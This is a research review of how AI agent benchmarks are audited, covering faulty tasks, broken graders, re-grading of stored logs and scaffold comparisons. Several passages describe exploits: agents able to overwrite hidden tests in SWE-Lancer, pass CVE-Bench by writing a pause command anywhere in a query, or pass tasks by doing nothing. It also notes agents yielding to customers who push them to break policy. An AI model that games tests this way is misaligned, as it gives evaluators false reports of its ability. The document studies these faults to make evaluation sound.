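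Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) reported a much lower figure in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. They had Claude Opus 4.7 read each task's instructions, tests and other files without running anything or seeing any attempts. The model had to imagine five experienced developers who were given only the prompt, and judge whether most of them could reliably write a solution that would pass the tests. It found major faults in 85 of the 731 tasks (12%). In SWE-bench Verified it found them in 21 of 500 (about 4%), compared with the 16% or more that OpenAI's engineers had established.

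Scale AI's own repair, which Dan and colleagues describe, was the most extensive, changing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on tasks that automated audits had flagged, and a final review covered the whole set. A second engineer then tested each rewritten instruction by solving the task from the text alone.

| Who checked | How | Result for SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
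| Wang and colleagues | A model read the files of all 731 tasks | 85 with a major fault (12%) |
| OpenAI, agents | Deep review of 286 tasks from a filter | 200 broken (27%) |
| OpenAI, engineers | Five people per task on the same 286 | 249 broken (34%) |
| Dan and colleagues | Audits and review of all 731 | 480 repaired or removed (66%) |

The 66% is not comparable with the other rows because in 223 of the repaired tasks the engineers changed only files used in grading, often so that the grader would run just the relevant tests instead of a project's entire test suite. Some of those changes fixed real failures, such as graders that ran out of memory, but others may have been cleanup. Excluding these 223 tasks leaves 257, or 35%, which is close to what OpenAI's engineers found.

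Repairing the tasks also showed that many faults had lowered models' scores. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with rewritten instructions. Every configuration they had tried failed 18 of these tasks before the rewrite, and all the leading systems solved 15 of those 18 afterwards. On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%, and at least one leading model solves every task. The fixes are still public and older than the models, so memorization could explain part of this performance.

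### Faults in other benchmarks

A wider study, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), presented the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for checking whether a task requires the skill it is meant to test, whether the grading matches what the agent achieved, and whether the benchmark's makers report its weaknesses. The researchers applied it to ten open benchmarks, chosen for their popularity and to cover every kind of agent ability. Where they suspected a fault, they ran an experiment to measure it.

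Seven of the ten had faulty tasks, seven had faulty grading, and all ten fell short in reporting. These are counts of benchmarks with at least one such problem, so they don't show what share of tasks is broken. The measured effects are more informative:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance software jobs | Agents can overwrite the hidden tests | 100% possible with no work done |
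| KernelBench | Code for graphics chips | Test inputs vary too little | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Use of websites | Loose text matching and an unchecked model as judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Use of a web browser | Live websites changed after release | 28 points too low |

The study also found that an agent that did nothing could pass 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench. The 28% loss given for OSWorld is the largest the fault could have caused. Websites had changed for 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks (28%), so the loss would be that large only if the agent would otherwise have passed all 13.

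Most of these errors inflate scores, whereas those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified mostly lowered them. This is partly because the researchers looked for exploits an agent could use, while OpenAI investigated why a good model had failed.

Wang and colleagues used a model to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major faults in 25.7% of them and minor ones in another 15.1%. The rate was lowest in mathematics (13.2%), where most answers are numbers, and highest in tests of safety and alignment (42.2%). Just over half of the faults in the safety tests concerned the grading, which often relies on a language model's judgment. Rates for individual benchmarks ranged from 6 of 200 tasks in SAGE-Eval to 115 of 116 in PrefCleanBench. When nearly every task is flagged, the model is probably flagging the design of the whole benchmark, so counting 115 separate faults is misleading.

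The 25.7% figure depends on how accurate the auditing model is. Experts who checked 56 of its major findings fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. The model also misses faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 repaired 22 of its 89 tasks. Reading only the files, the model had found major faults in five tasks and minor faults in 19. When it could also read run logs, it found 14 of the 21 separate faults that the researchers identified from those repairs.

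Dropping the tasks with major faults raised the top SWE-bench Verified score from 79.2% to 84.1%, and also dropping those with minor faults raised it to 90.8%. This is weaker evidence than it looks that tests were failing correct solutions, because removing tasks that models tend to fail raises scores whether or not the tasks are broken, and the auditor had seen the failed runs. Wang and colleagues report a statistical test to counter this concern. They also warn that someone could selectively drop flagged tasks to inflate a model's score.

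### Can a model do the auditing?

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, put that question to a tool named BenchGuard, released in April. It gives a language model the four parts that define a task and asks for contradictions between them. Its taxonomy has a category for each part, with 14 subcategories in all:

- *Ground truth* (3 subcategories): the reference solution uses the wrong logic, data or format.
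- *Evaluation* (5): the grading script doesn't match the instructions, checks too little, or sets the wrong tolerance.
- *Instruction* (3): the task is underspecified, contradictory or impossible.
- *Environment* (3): software is missing, file paths are wrong, or resources run short.

BenchGuard first audited ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to check. The audit found 12 defects that the benchmark's makers confirmed. In one, the instructions name a heart recording sampled at 1,000 hertz, but the reference solution reads a different file sampled at 100 hertz. In another, the instructions ask for drugs in a chemical notation, but the grader looks for their names, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

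These 12 cannot be used to measure how much BenchGuard misses, because the audit itself found them. BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, allowed a fairer test because human experts had separately revised 17 of its 50 tasks. Tu and colleagues split those revisions into 24 issues. Five models together identified 20 of the 24 (83.3%), and the best single model identified 13 (54.2%). All five models also caught an error the experts had missed, a reference solution that silently dropped two samples.

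The audit of 50 tasks cost under $15. The models produced 383 findings, including duplicates, and a person still has to judge which are real. In Scale AI's repair, engineers rejected the automated flags on 45 of 200 tasks, and most of the rejected flags claimed that the instructions gave the answer away. Automated audits are therefore a cheap way to find tasks that may be broken, but their raw counts don't show what share of tasks are broken.

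### Tests of dangerous capabilities

The evidence is thinner for the tests that matter most for judgments of risk. In cybersecurity, Zhu and colleagues found two faults that made models look more dangerous than they were in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real flaws in web applications. The first involved an attack in which the intruder tells a database to pause if a guess about its contents is right, and learns the answer from the delay. The grader checked the database's log for the pause command but did not check that the database had carried it out. An agent could pass by writing the command anywhere in a query, which overstated success by 32.5 percentage points. The second involved another attack, which agents kept passing in trial runs because they could reach the target server directly from the same network. Closing that route cut success rates by 10%.

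*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) traced how agents reached the flag in 1,435 attempts at 240 capture-the-flag challenges from four benchmarks. In these challenges, an agent proves a break-in by submitting a secret string, the flag. The study argues that counting solves overstates cyber ability because it treats a demonstrated exploit the same as other ways of getting the string. Memorised solutions make this risk worse.

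The audits above give only indirect evidence about tests of biological and chemical risk. BIXBench tests ordinary analysis of biological data, and none of Wang and colleagues' 22 safety benchmarks is devoted to biological or chemical weapons. Outside auditors need access to the tasks, graders and answers, and there are good reasons not to publish those for a test about making a weapon, so the makers of such tests are best placed to find any faults in them.

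### Who audits, and why they look at failures

Most auditors have a stake in the result. OpenAI's models are scored on the tests it audited, and strict tests lower their scores. Scale AI was repairing its own product. Their findings may still be right, and OpenAI reversed its own advice after its second audit. But the clearest examples of inflated scores came from the academic study of ten benchmarks.

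Looking at failures also takes less work. Having six engineers review each of 138 problems required at least 828 reviews, and all 500 problems would have required 3,000. A failed attempt also gives the reviewer an error message and some code to check against the instructions. A false pass has no error message, so somebody has to notice what the tests leave out and write a new test to expose it. Scale AI's engineers generally did not write new tests, and they discarded 33 of the 34 tasks whose main fault was insufficient testing.

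The choice of which tasks or runs to review largely determines what an audit can find. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed 150 failures and judged that 15.3% were scored wrongly, but because it reviewed only failures, it could not have found a false pass. OpenAI's breakdown of SWE-bench Verified has no separate category for weak tests, although Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that agents can pass 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks without a correct fix. Lenient tests were the most common problem in the random sample of SWE-Bench Pro tasks on LessWrong.

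Even so, the selection of failures does not fully explain the false fails in SWE-Bench Pro. In Datacurve's random sample, the rate of wrong rejections was nearly three times the rate of wrong acceptances. Of the 480 tasks that Scale AI repaired or removed, 403 had faults that make correct solutions fail and 56 had faults that make a task too easy. Other benchmarks may well be too lenient, as most of those in the checklist study were. Tests taken from one programmer's change tend to be too strict, while graders that only match text or look for a word in a log tend to be too lenient.

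Audits also go out of date. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), by Terminal-Bench's maintainers, treats auditing as recurring maintenance, partly because a task that relies on an online service can become easier or harder after the audit. The maintainers also require the reference solution to pass reliably within the task's time and computing limits.

Auditing only failed tasks is a sensible way to find ones to repair, but it gives a poor estimate of how many tasks in a benchmark are broken. A reliable estimate requires a random sample and a review of passes as well as failures. With six engineers per task, a random sample of 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified would have taken 600 reviews, fewer than OpenAI's audit used. If 30% of the sample had been broken, the margin of error would have been about nine percentage points either way.

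## Re-reading and re-grading stored runs

Audits of tasks show where a benchmark could go wrong, but not how the grader handled a particular attempt, which researchers can check in run logs. Some rerun the grading code on the logged actions. Others read the logs, or have a language model read them, and decide whether the recorded verdict was right. Neither method reruns the tested model, so a change in the score cannot come from the model doing better or worse the second time.

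### A grader that did not run

Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recomputed parts of the public leaderboards of τ²-bench and HAL, the project behind the CORE-Bench correction, from the logs and code their maintainers publish. Liu accepted the benchmarks' tasks and scoring rules and checked only whether the software had applied and recorded them correctly. Liu found four errors, none of which made the software stop.

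The first concerns τ-bench Airline, in which an agent serves a simulated customer by calling tools that read or change a database of flight reservations. HAL ran nine models on it with two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, written for this benchmark, and the Generalist, which HAL built for many benchmarks. On the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist's published score was 13 points lower than Tool-Calling's. That seemed to fit an earlier finding. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) had reported that task-specific scaffolds beat the Generalist in 20 of 24 comparisons on two other benchmarks.

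τ-bench grades an attempt only when the conversation formally ends. Either the agent calls a tool that closes the case, such as a transfer to a human colleague, or the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. The Generalist works through its own loop, sends the customer one last message and exits. The customer usually does not answer with the stop marker, so the grader never checks the database and the harness records a score of zero. As a result, the grader scored only 51% of the Generalist's attempts, compared with 98% of Tool-Calling's. The ungraded attempts had not run out of steps, since they stopped after a median of nine actions, far below the limit.

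Liu extracted the agent's own tool calls from the logs, replayed them in a copy of the environment, and applied τ-bench's rule to the result. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and its 13-point deficit became a tie. (The two accuracy figures also include a tenth model, Claude Opus 4, which HAL never ran with Tool-Calling.)

| Model | Tool-Calling, re-graded | Generalist, published | Generalist, every attempt graded |
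|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The tie is an average across models whose results differ considerably. When every attempt is graded, the Generalist is 11 points ahead with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11 points behind with o3. It still trails with seven of the nine models, but five of those gaps are three points or less, and 40 to 82 attempts per model are too few to settle differences that small.

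The rise to 0.43 also overstates how much skill the grader had missed. Most of the rise comes from tasks whose reference solution only looks things up, and τ-bench passes any attempt at those tasks that leaves the database unchanged. That is probably why an agent that did nothing could pass 38% of the airline tasks in Zhu and colleagues' study. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's score rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. That gain comes from 23 clear false fails, in which the agent had made the required change but the grader never checked for it.

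### The grader's actions in the agent's record

Liu could tell which attempts the grader had scored because the grader left traces in the logs. τ-bench finds out what the database should look like by resetting it and running the reference solution through the same function that the agent used. That function adds every action to a list, and HAL stored the list as the agent's actions. Liu compared these lists with the tool calls in the models' raw output and found the grader's actions in 68% of HAL's 2,334 public airline records. In 58 records, the complete correct sequence of actions appears even though the agent called no tools.

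This error does not change any score, but it can mislead people who re-read the logs. A reviewer who saw a full correct solution next to a recorded failure would wrongly suspect a false fail. For tasks whose reference solution has at least two steps, Liu replayed the stored actions exactly as recorded and got the recorded score in only 70% of cases. Agreement rose to 92% when Liu removed the grader's actions before replaying.

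The grader's actions usually come at the end of a record, but trimming the end does not remove them all. When the agent had transferred the customer to a human, HAL's harness added its closing message after the grading, so the grader's actions are in the middle of the record. In a first report in September 2026, Liu checked only the ends of records and wrongly counted 73 such attempts as ungraded, then posted a correction in November.

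### Costs counted twice

HAL also reports what each run cost, so that readers can weigh accuracy against price. Its logging tool records a single model call as two nested entries, one for the library that the scaffold calls and one for the request that the library sends to the model's provider. Both entries carry the same token count, and HAL's code added up all entries, so it counted some calls twice. In the 134 runs with logs that Liu checked, the reported total was exactly double the true one in 70 and correct in 46. HAL's page *TAU-bench Airline* lists one run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, but Liu puts its real cost at $74.99.

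HAL doubled some costs and not others, depending on the scaffold and the model's provider, which distorts comparisons between scaffolds. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, HAL reported correct costs for all ten runs of one scaffold but about twice the true cost for most runs of the other two. A scaffold that appears to cost twice as much as another may therefore cost the same. Kapoor and colleagues had removed the redundant entries when they prepared the logs for their own analysis, but the code for the cost column still included them.

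### Re-grading old runs with new code

When the maintainers of τ²-bench change the grading code, old scores no longer match new ones. They offer a command that re-grades old run logs so that people can compare them. Liu ran it on public logs under four versions of the code, and found that the re-grades could move scores a long way:

| Tasks | What changed | Effect of the re-grade | What users learned |
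|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Fixes to the grading code | One model rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth | The release notes warned that old and new scores were not comparable |
| Airline | Passing criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | Models moved by between −7 and +2.5 points, and two swapped places | The release notes listed the fixes without a warning |
| Telecom | The command rebuilt the wrong environment | Four sets of runs lost 59 to 82 points | The command printed a warning for each failed call, then an ordinary-looking score |

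The telecom scores fell because the command identifies "solo" mode, which some τ²-bench runs use, by checking for one particular agent name. Four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the command treated them as ordinary runs and rebuilt the environment without the simulated customer's tools. Each customer action in the log then failed with a "not found" message. Since version 1.0.1, the command has continued past such mismatches, so it graded a database without the customer's changes. A fifth file, from the agent with the expected name, kept its original score.

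In one case a score fell from 0.99 to 0.17, a drop large enough to make most people look again. The airline changes are easier to miss, because seven points looks like an ordinary difference between two models. They flipped 77 of 800 attempts, some from fail to pass and others from pass to fail, so some of the changes cancel out in the averages.

### How the maintainers responded, and what Liu proposes

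Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. The HAL team checked them against its stored logs, confirmed all three on 7 October, and posted notices on the leaderboard. In the notices, the team describes the Generalist's airline scores as a lower bound and says it has not yet recalculated the costs. The published numbers and stored logs are unchanged. By 3 November the maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied, and a volunteer's fix for the solo-mode check was still waiting for approval.

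Liu argues that one extra number or label, which the software could already have supplied, would have exposed each error:

- The share of attempts that the grader actually scored, printed beside the accuracy.
- The cost summed over outermost log entries only, along with its ratio to the sum over all entries. A ratio of exactly two is a sign of double counting.
- A label on every logged action that says whether it came from the agent, the simulated user or the grader.
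- The version of the grading code and task data behind each score, and a list of every result that a re-grade changes. The command should also fail, not just warn, when too many replayed actions go wrong.
- A file of known errors inside each archive, since a notice on a web page does not travel with downloaded logs.

Liu expects similar errors in other leaderboards, because every interactive benchmark needs some event to trigger grading and each new scaffold may end its conversations differently. The search took only a few days and covered two carefully maintained projects, which is reason to suspect that such errors are common, but two leaderboards are too few to estimate how common. Liu also cites an audit of 50 code repositories, none of which reported how many runs had failed or been skipped.

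### Test tasks among a scaffold's examples

HAL had found a serious fault in its own airline results a year earlier. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts across nine benchmarks and searched some of the logs with Docent, a tool in which a language model reads each log and flags behaviour that matches a written description. They found that a third scaffold, Few Shot, from τ-bench's official code, gave the model worked examples that included tasks from the test itself. HAL, which had by then spent about $1,000 on these runs, left them out of its analysis and removed them from the leaderboard, with a notice dated 8 December 2025.

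The scores alone would not have revealed the leak. In Liu's figures, Few Shot beat Tool-Calling with five of the nine models, by as much as 22 points with GPT-4.1, but did worse with the other four, by 16 points with DeepSeek V3. The two scaffolds also differ in other ways, so nobody can subtract the leak's effect from the scores, and HAL was right to withdraw the results.

The logs also showed obstacles unrelated to the agents' skill, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. On three benchmarks, agents met at least one in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. One benchmark told agents to return a blank answer if they could not find the information, while the scaffold told them to return an answer and set a flag. Some models wrote an explanation in the answer field and lost points. The logs do not show how many failures the obstacles caused, because an agent that got past one might have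 failed at a later step. Kapoor and colleagues say that measuring this would require replaying each attempt from the point of failure with the obstacle removed, which they could not afford.

### Half of the τ-bench Airline tasks

Liu re-graded the Generalist's attempts assuming τ-bench's answer key was correct, but Kirgis and colleagues questioned the key. They examined the logs of 13 models on τ-bench Airline, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, starting with tasks that almost no model passed or on which stronger models did relatively worse. They used these tasks to write a rubric. Two language models read each failed run with the policy and the answer key, and judged whether the benchmark was at fault. The researchers then checked every task by hand.

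They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks:

- In nine, the answer key contradicts the airline's written policy. For example, it expects the agent to cancel a ticket that the policy says it may not cancel.
- In eight, the simulated customer's instructions are ambiguous. One does not make clear which reservation the customer wants to cancel.
- In eight, the database, a tool or the grader is wrong. In one, the tool for upgrading a seat changes only the price. Another asks the agent to cancel a trip whose date has already passed.

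The team measured reliability as the chance that a model passes a task on all five attempts. Averaged over the 13 models, reliability was 20.8% on the whole benchmark and 40.0% on the 25 tasks that remained after the researchers dropped the faulty ones.

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) had already asked the same question in *SABER*, and reported wrong answer keys in both the airline and retail parts of τ-bench. In one retail task, the policy requires customers to exchange a product for a different version, but the answer key swaps it for an identical item. In one airline task, the key gives a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only after the customer has changed or cancelled the booking.

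Kirgis and colleagues learned of this work only after they had finished their own, so the two audits check each other. The table compares them, and adds the verdicts of the two language models before anyone corrected them:

| Who reviewed the 50 airline tasks | Tasks flagged as faulty | Of these, also flagged by Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues, by hand | 25 | 25 |
| Cuadron and colleagues | 24 | 20 |
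| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 |

The two human audits both flagged the same 20 tasks, compared with about 12 expected if they had picked tasks at random. This is strong evidence that those 20 are faulty. The audits disagreed about nine others, so the share of faulty tasks could range from 40% (flagged by both) to 58% (flagged by either).

### Did dropping tasks make the test easier?

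Part of the rise could come from losing hard tasks, not faulty ones, as with the SWE-bench Verified tasks that Wang and colleagues dropped. The published figures allow a rough check. If the 25 remaining tasks averaged 40.0% and all 50 averaged 20.8%, the dropped tasks averaged

$$2 \times 20.8\% - 40.0\% = 1.6\%$$

Models almost never passed a dropped task five times in a row. This could mean the tasks were either impossible or very hard.

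HAL's reliability pages help to separate the two. They list single-attempt pass rates for 13 agents, on the full task set in *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* and without 24 tasks with known faults in *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The averages are about 44% and 62%, so agents passed roughly a quarter of their attempts at the 24 dropped tasks. At least some of those tasks were therefore passable, though not reliably. Ambiguous instructions would have this effect. If the simulated customer acts on the expected reading half of the time, a perfect agent passes half of its attempts but has only a 1 in 32 chance of passing five in a row. This helps explain why dropping the faulty tasks nearly doubled the five-pass score but raised the single-attempt average by only 40%.

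None of this shows how models would do on the same tasks after a repair. If they still never passed a repaired task five times in a row, the benchmark score would stay at about 20%. It would reach 40% only if the repaired tasks were as easy as the others. The faulty tasks may well be harder than average, since a task with more rules and steps gives its author more chances to make a mistake. But one of the signals Kirgis and colleagues used suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. Weak models should fail a merely hard task more often than strong models do, but on some of these tasks the strong models failed more often.

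Cuadron and colleagues repaired the faulty tasks instead of dropping them and published the result as τ-bench Verified. Repair is the better way to measure the effect of the faults because it keeps the benchmark's range of situations, but a clearer instruction can also make a task easier than its author intended.

Both ways of correcting the benchmark may leave false passes in place. Under Kirgis and colleagues' rubric, the reviewer stops once a run turns out to be a pass, so the audit could not catch an agent that passed by doing nothing, and their 40.0% may still include such passes.

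### Recorded failures in five computer-use benchmarks

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* extends this kind of review to agents that operate websites and desktop software. The researchers sampled 150 public run logs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, and judged 23 of those verdicts wrong (15.3%, 95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). Sixteen were false fails (10.7% of the sample) and seven came from broken tasks (4.7%). Another five logs did not contain enough evidence to decide.

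| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | False fails | Broken tasks | Share of verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (office administration) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (questions about the live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

The type of error depends on how the benchmark works. WebArena compares an agent's answer with stored text, and its grader rejected a correct list of book recommendations. AssistantBench sends agents to live websites, where one agent got an error from one search engine and a test to prove it was human from another. In OSWorld, one task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. WorkArena checks fields in a business database, and none of the 24 failures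 reviewed had a wrong verdict, but with so few reviewed, the true rate could still be as high as about 12%. The overall rate also depends on the mix of benchmarks in the sample, and more than a third of the logs came from OSWorld.

The researchers checked no passes, so the audit cannot show whether the five benchmarks score agents too low overall.

The interval of 10.4% to 22.0% accounts only for chance in which logs the researchers sampled, not for disagreement among their reviewers. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model read all 150 logs, and two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including every log on which the two models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure. On those 104, the Claude model judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 judged 13.5% wrong, and the two human groups judged 13.5% and 20.2% wrong. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases for this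 set, so the reviewers would probably agree more on a random sample. The final verdicts on the other 46 logs rest only on the two models' agreement.

### Errors in the review itself

Most of these reviews use a language model to read the logs, because a single log can run to millions of tokens. Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that a model judge can also make grading errors. Someone then has to check the judge, then check that check, and so on indefinitely. Reading long logs several times also costs money that an evaluator could spend on more tasks or runs.

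They reply that judging a run is easier than doing the task, so a model that loses track of a task over thousands of steps may still recognise one kind of mistake in a finished record. They also say that the judge needs to read the full logs only a few times while researchers refine the rubric, and that an evaluator learns more from reading a few logs closely than from extra runs. They do not claim that the method is free of error.

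Their own results support this reply only in part. GPT-5 caught 23 of the 25 faulty airline tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 24, but they also flagged 12 and nine tasks, respectively, that the researchers considered sound. An evaluator who relied on either model alone would have concluded that about two thirds of the benchmark was faulty instead of half, and could have dropped sound tasks that models had failed.

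Judges do better on narrower questions. Kapoor and colleagues checked by hand 116 logs that their judge had flagged for problems such as breaking an instruction, and the judge was right in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the benchmark. They did not check the unflagged logs, because that would have meant reading long records in full. The number of problems the judge missed is therefore unknown, which matters if the aim is to find rare dangerous behaviour.

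A judge can also miss an error because the log is incomplete. In the computer-use audit, removing the screenshots reduced the number of false fails GPT-5.5 found from 14 to eight, and the number the Claude model found from ten to six. An evaluator who stored only the text would have overestimated the graders' accuracy.

Liu's re-grading avoids the problem of model judges because it replays actions and compares databases by fixed rules. The replay can also be checked against known results. Liu re-ran the grader at the recorded end of each attempt it had already scored, and got the recorded score for all 1,951 records. This method works only when a program can decide whether the agent succeeded. A person or a model has to judge a written plan or a conversation.

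Log analysis can also reveal differences in model behavior that a re-grade cannot. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 sound airline tasks in which the customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same score for passing five times in a row, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in to the customer roughly four times as often.

All of this depends on access to the logs. Liu could find HAL's errors only because HAL's logs are open. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release the logs of their own tests when they publish a model. They expect resistance over privacy, trade secrets and the risk that test answers leak into training data, and suggest anonymised logs and restricted access for independent evaluators.

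## Controlled comparisons: changing the scaffold, the harness or the budget

To find out how a model would have done with better tools, more memory or more time, an evaluator has to run it again, changing only one part of the pipeline. In such experiments, larger budgets matter a great deal in hacking tests but hardly at all in some coding tests, and a new scaffold can add 25 points or nothing.

### METR's move to a new harness

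METR built its own harness, Vivaria, in 2023. In January 2026 METR replaced it with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). To see whether the move changed results, METR compared five models on the original 170 tasks under both. The table gives their 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
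| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2 to 18.1) | 6.0 (2.8 to 12.4) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29 to 94) | 59 (27 to 114) | +5% |
| o3 | 94 (49 to 171) | 78 (39 to 150) | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56 to 247) | 164 (71 to 437) | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104 to 1,285) | 270 (106 to 1,258) | −7% |

The two intervals overlap for every model, but that proves little. The intervals largely reflect chance in which tasks make up the suite, and here the tasks were the same on both sides. METR therefore used a paired t-test, which compares the harnesses task by task. If $d_i$ is a model's success rate on task $i$ under Vivaria minus its rate under Inspect, the test computes

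$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d / \sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, $s_d$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of tasks. A task that is equally hard under both harnesses contributes a difference near zero, so task difficulty drops out.

The test found a significant difference only for GPT-4o and o3, and both did better under Vivaria. Sonnet 4.5's 42-minute gain under Inspect could be due to chance, although it looks more dramatic, because small changes in success rates can move a horizon a long way, and a few lucky runs on long tasks can produce such changes. On a METR curve with a slope of 1, raising the horizon from 122 to 164 minutes raises the pass rate from 50% to about 57% on a two-hour task and from 89% to 92% on a 15-minute task.

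METR took the results for GPT-4o and o3 as reasonable evidence that these models are somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, and that the Vivaria scaffold happened to suit them better. The experiment therefore changed both the harness and the scaffold, and these data cannot show which one made the difference. Results on individual tasks did not resolve this either. Average scores were higher under Vivaria on 51 tasks and under Inspect on 31, but the difference was significant on only three tasks, and METR found no systematic pattern in the outliers.

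### METR's new tasks

METR also changed its tasks in the same release, which it called Time Horizon 1.1. It removed 15 tasks, added 73, redefined 40, and updated only the human time estimate for another 13. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

The published horizons changed more than they had in the harness comparison. GPT-5's rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and an early GPT-4's fell 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Because the horizons of recent models rose and those of older models fell, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, or from 2.2 doublings a year to 2.8.

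These figures mix the new tasks, the new harness and chance. For three models METR ran all four combinations, which helps to separate the effects (50% horizons in minutes):

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks raised o3's time horizon by 23% under Vivaria and 53% under Inspect. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. The paired test had found a harness effect for o3, but it did not reappear, and the harness effect for GPT-4o shrank to about a minute.

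Neither experiment included GPT-5 or the GPT-4 version whose horizon fell 57%, so nobody can divide up their changes in this way. METR ran another early GPT-4 on the new tasks in Vivaria, because the developer was about to retire the model. Its horizon fell 35%, and none of that drop can be due to a change of harness.

METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so measure a slightly different quantity, in which case neither suite is wrong. Still, the estimated pace of progress since 2023 rose by about a quarter although no model had changed. The trend since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the three earliest models. The curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March affects all these January figures, on both sides of each comparison.

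### Specialised scaffolds

Claude Opus 4.5 passed 16 more CORE-Bench tasks when HAL swapped its own scaffold for Claude Code. Readers of METR's results have long suspected that its plain scaffolds also hold models back. METR tested this directly in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026).

METR usually uses two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the agent acts, sees the result and repeats. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. Claude Code and Codex have much longer prompts, and their developers have tuned them for their own models. A METR researcher ran Opus 4.5 with ReAct and with Claude Code, and GPT-5 with Triframe and with Codex.

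The researcher compared the results by bootstrapping, drawing many random resamples of the data and recomputing both horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, almost exactly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it was probably a little worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Products that work well for programmers gained nothing here, possibly because they usually have a person checking in on them and METR's tasks have none. In the logs, GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan to the end, identified its solution as poor, and submitted it anyway.

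This null result is careful but narrow. The researcher described the wrappers that connected the products to Inspect as rough, and had to re-score some correct answers that METR's scoring code had rejected because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. With error bars as wide as METR's, the test could also have missed a moderate gain. Together with the CORE-Bench case, the result does show that the 36-point gain depends on the tasks and on the scaffold Claude Code replaces, and is not a fixed property of Claude Code or Opus 4.5.

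A much-quoted estimate puts the effect of a good scaffold at up to 20%. It comes from Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, published by Epoch AI, and the figures in their footnote do not quite match it:

| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 70.2% with a custom scaffold | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o | 23% with SWE-Agent | 33.2% with Agentless | 10.2 |
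| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% with Epoch's tools | 57.6% with Agentless | 24.6 |

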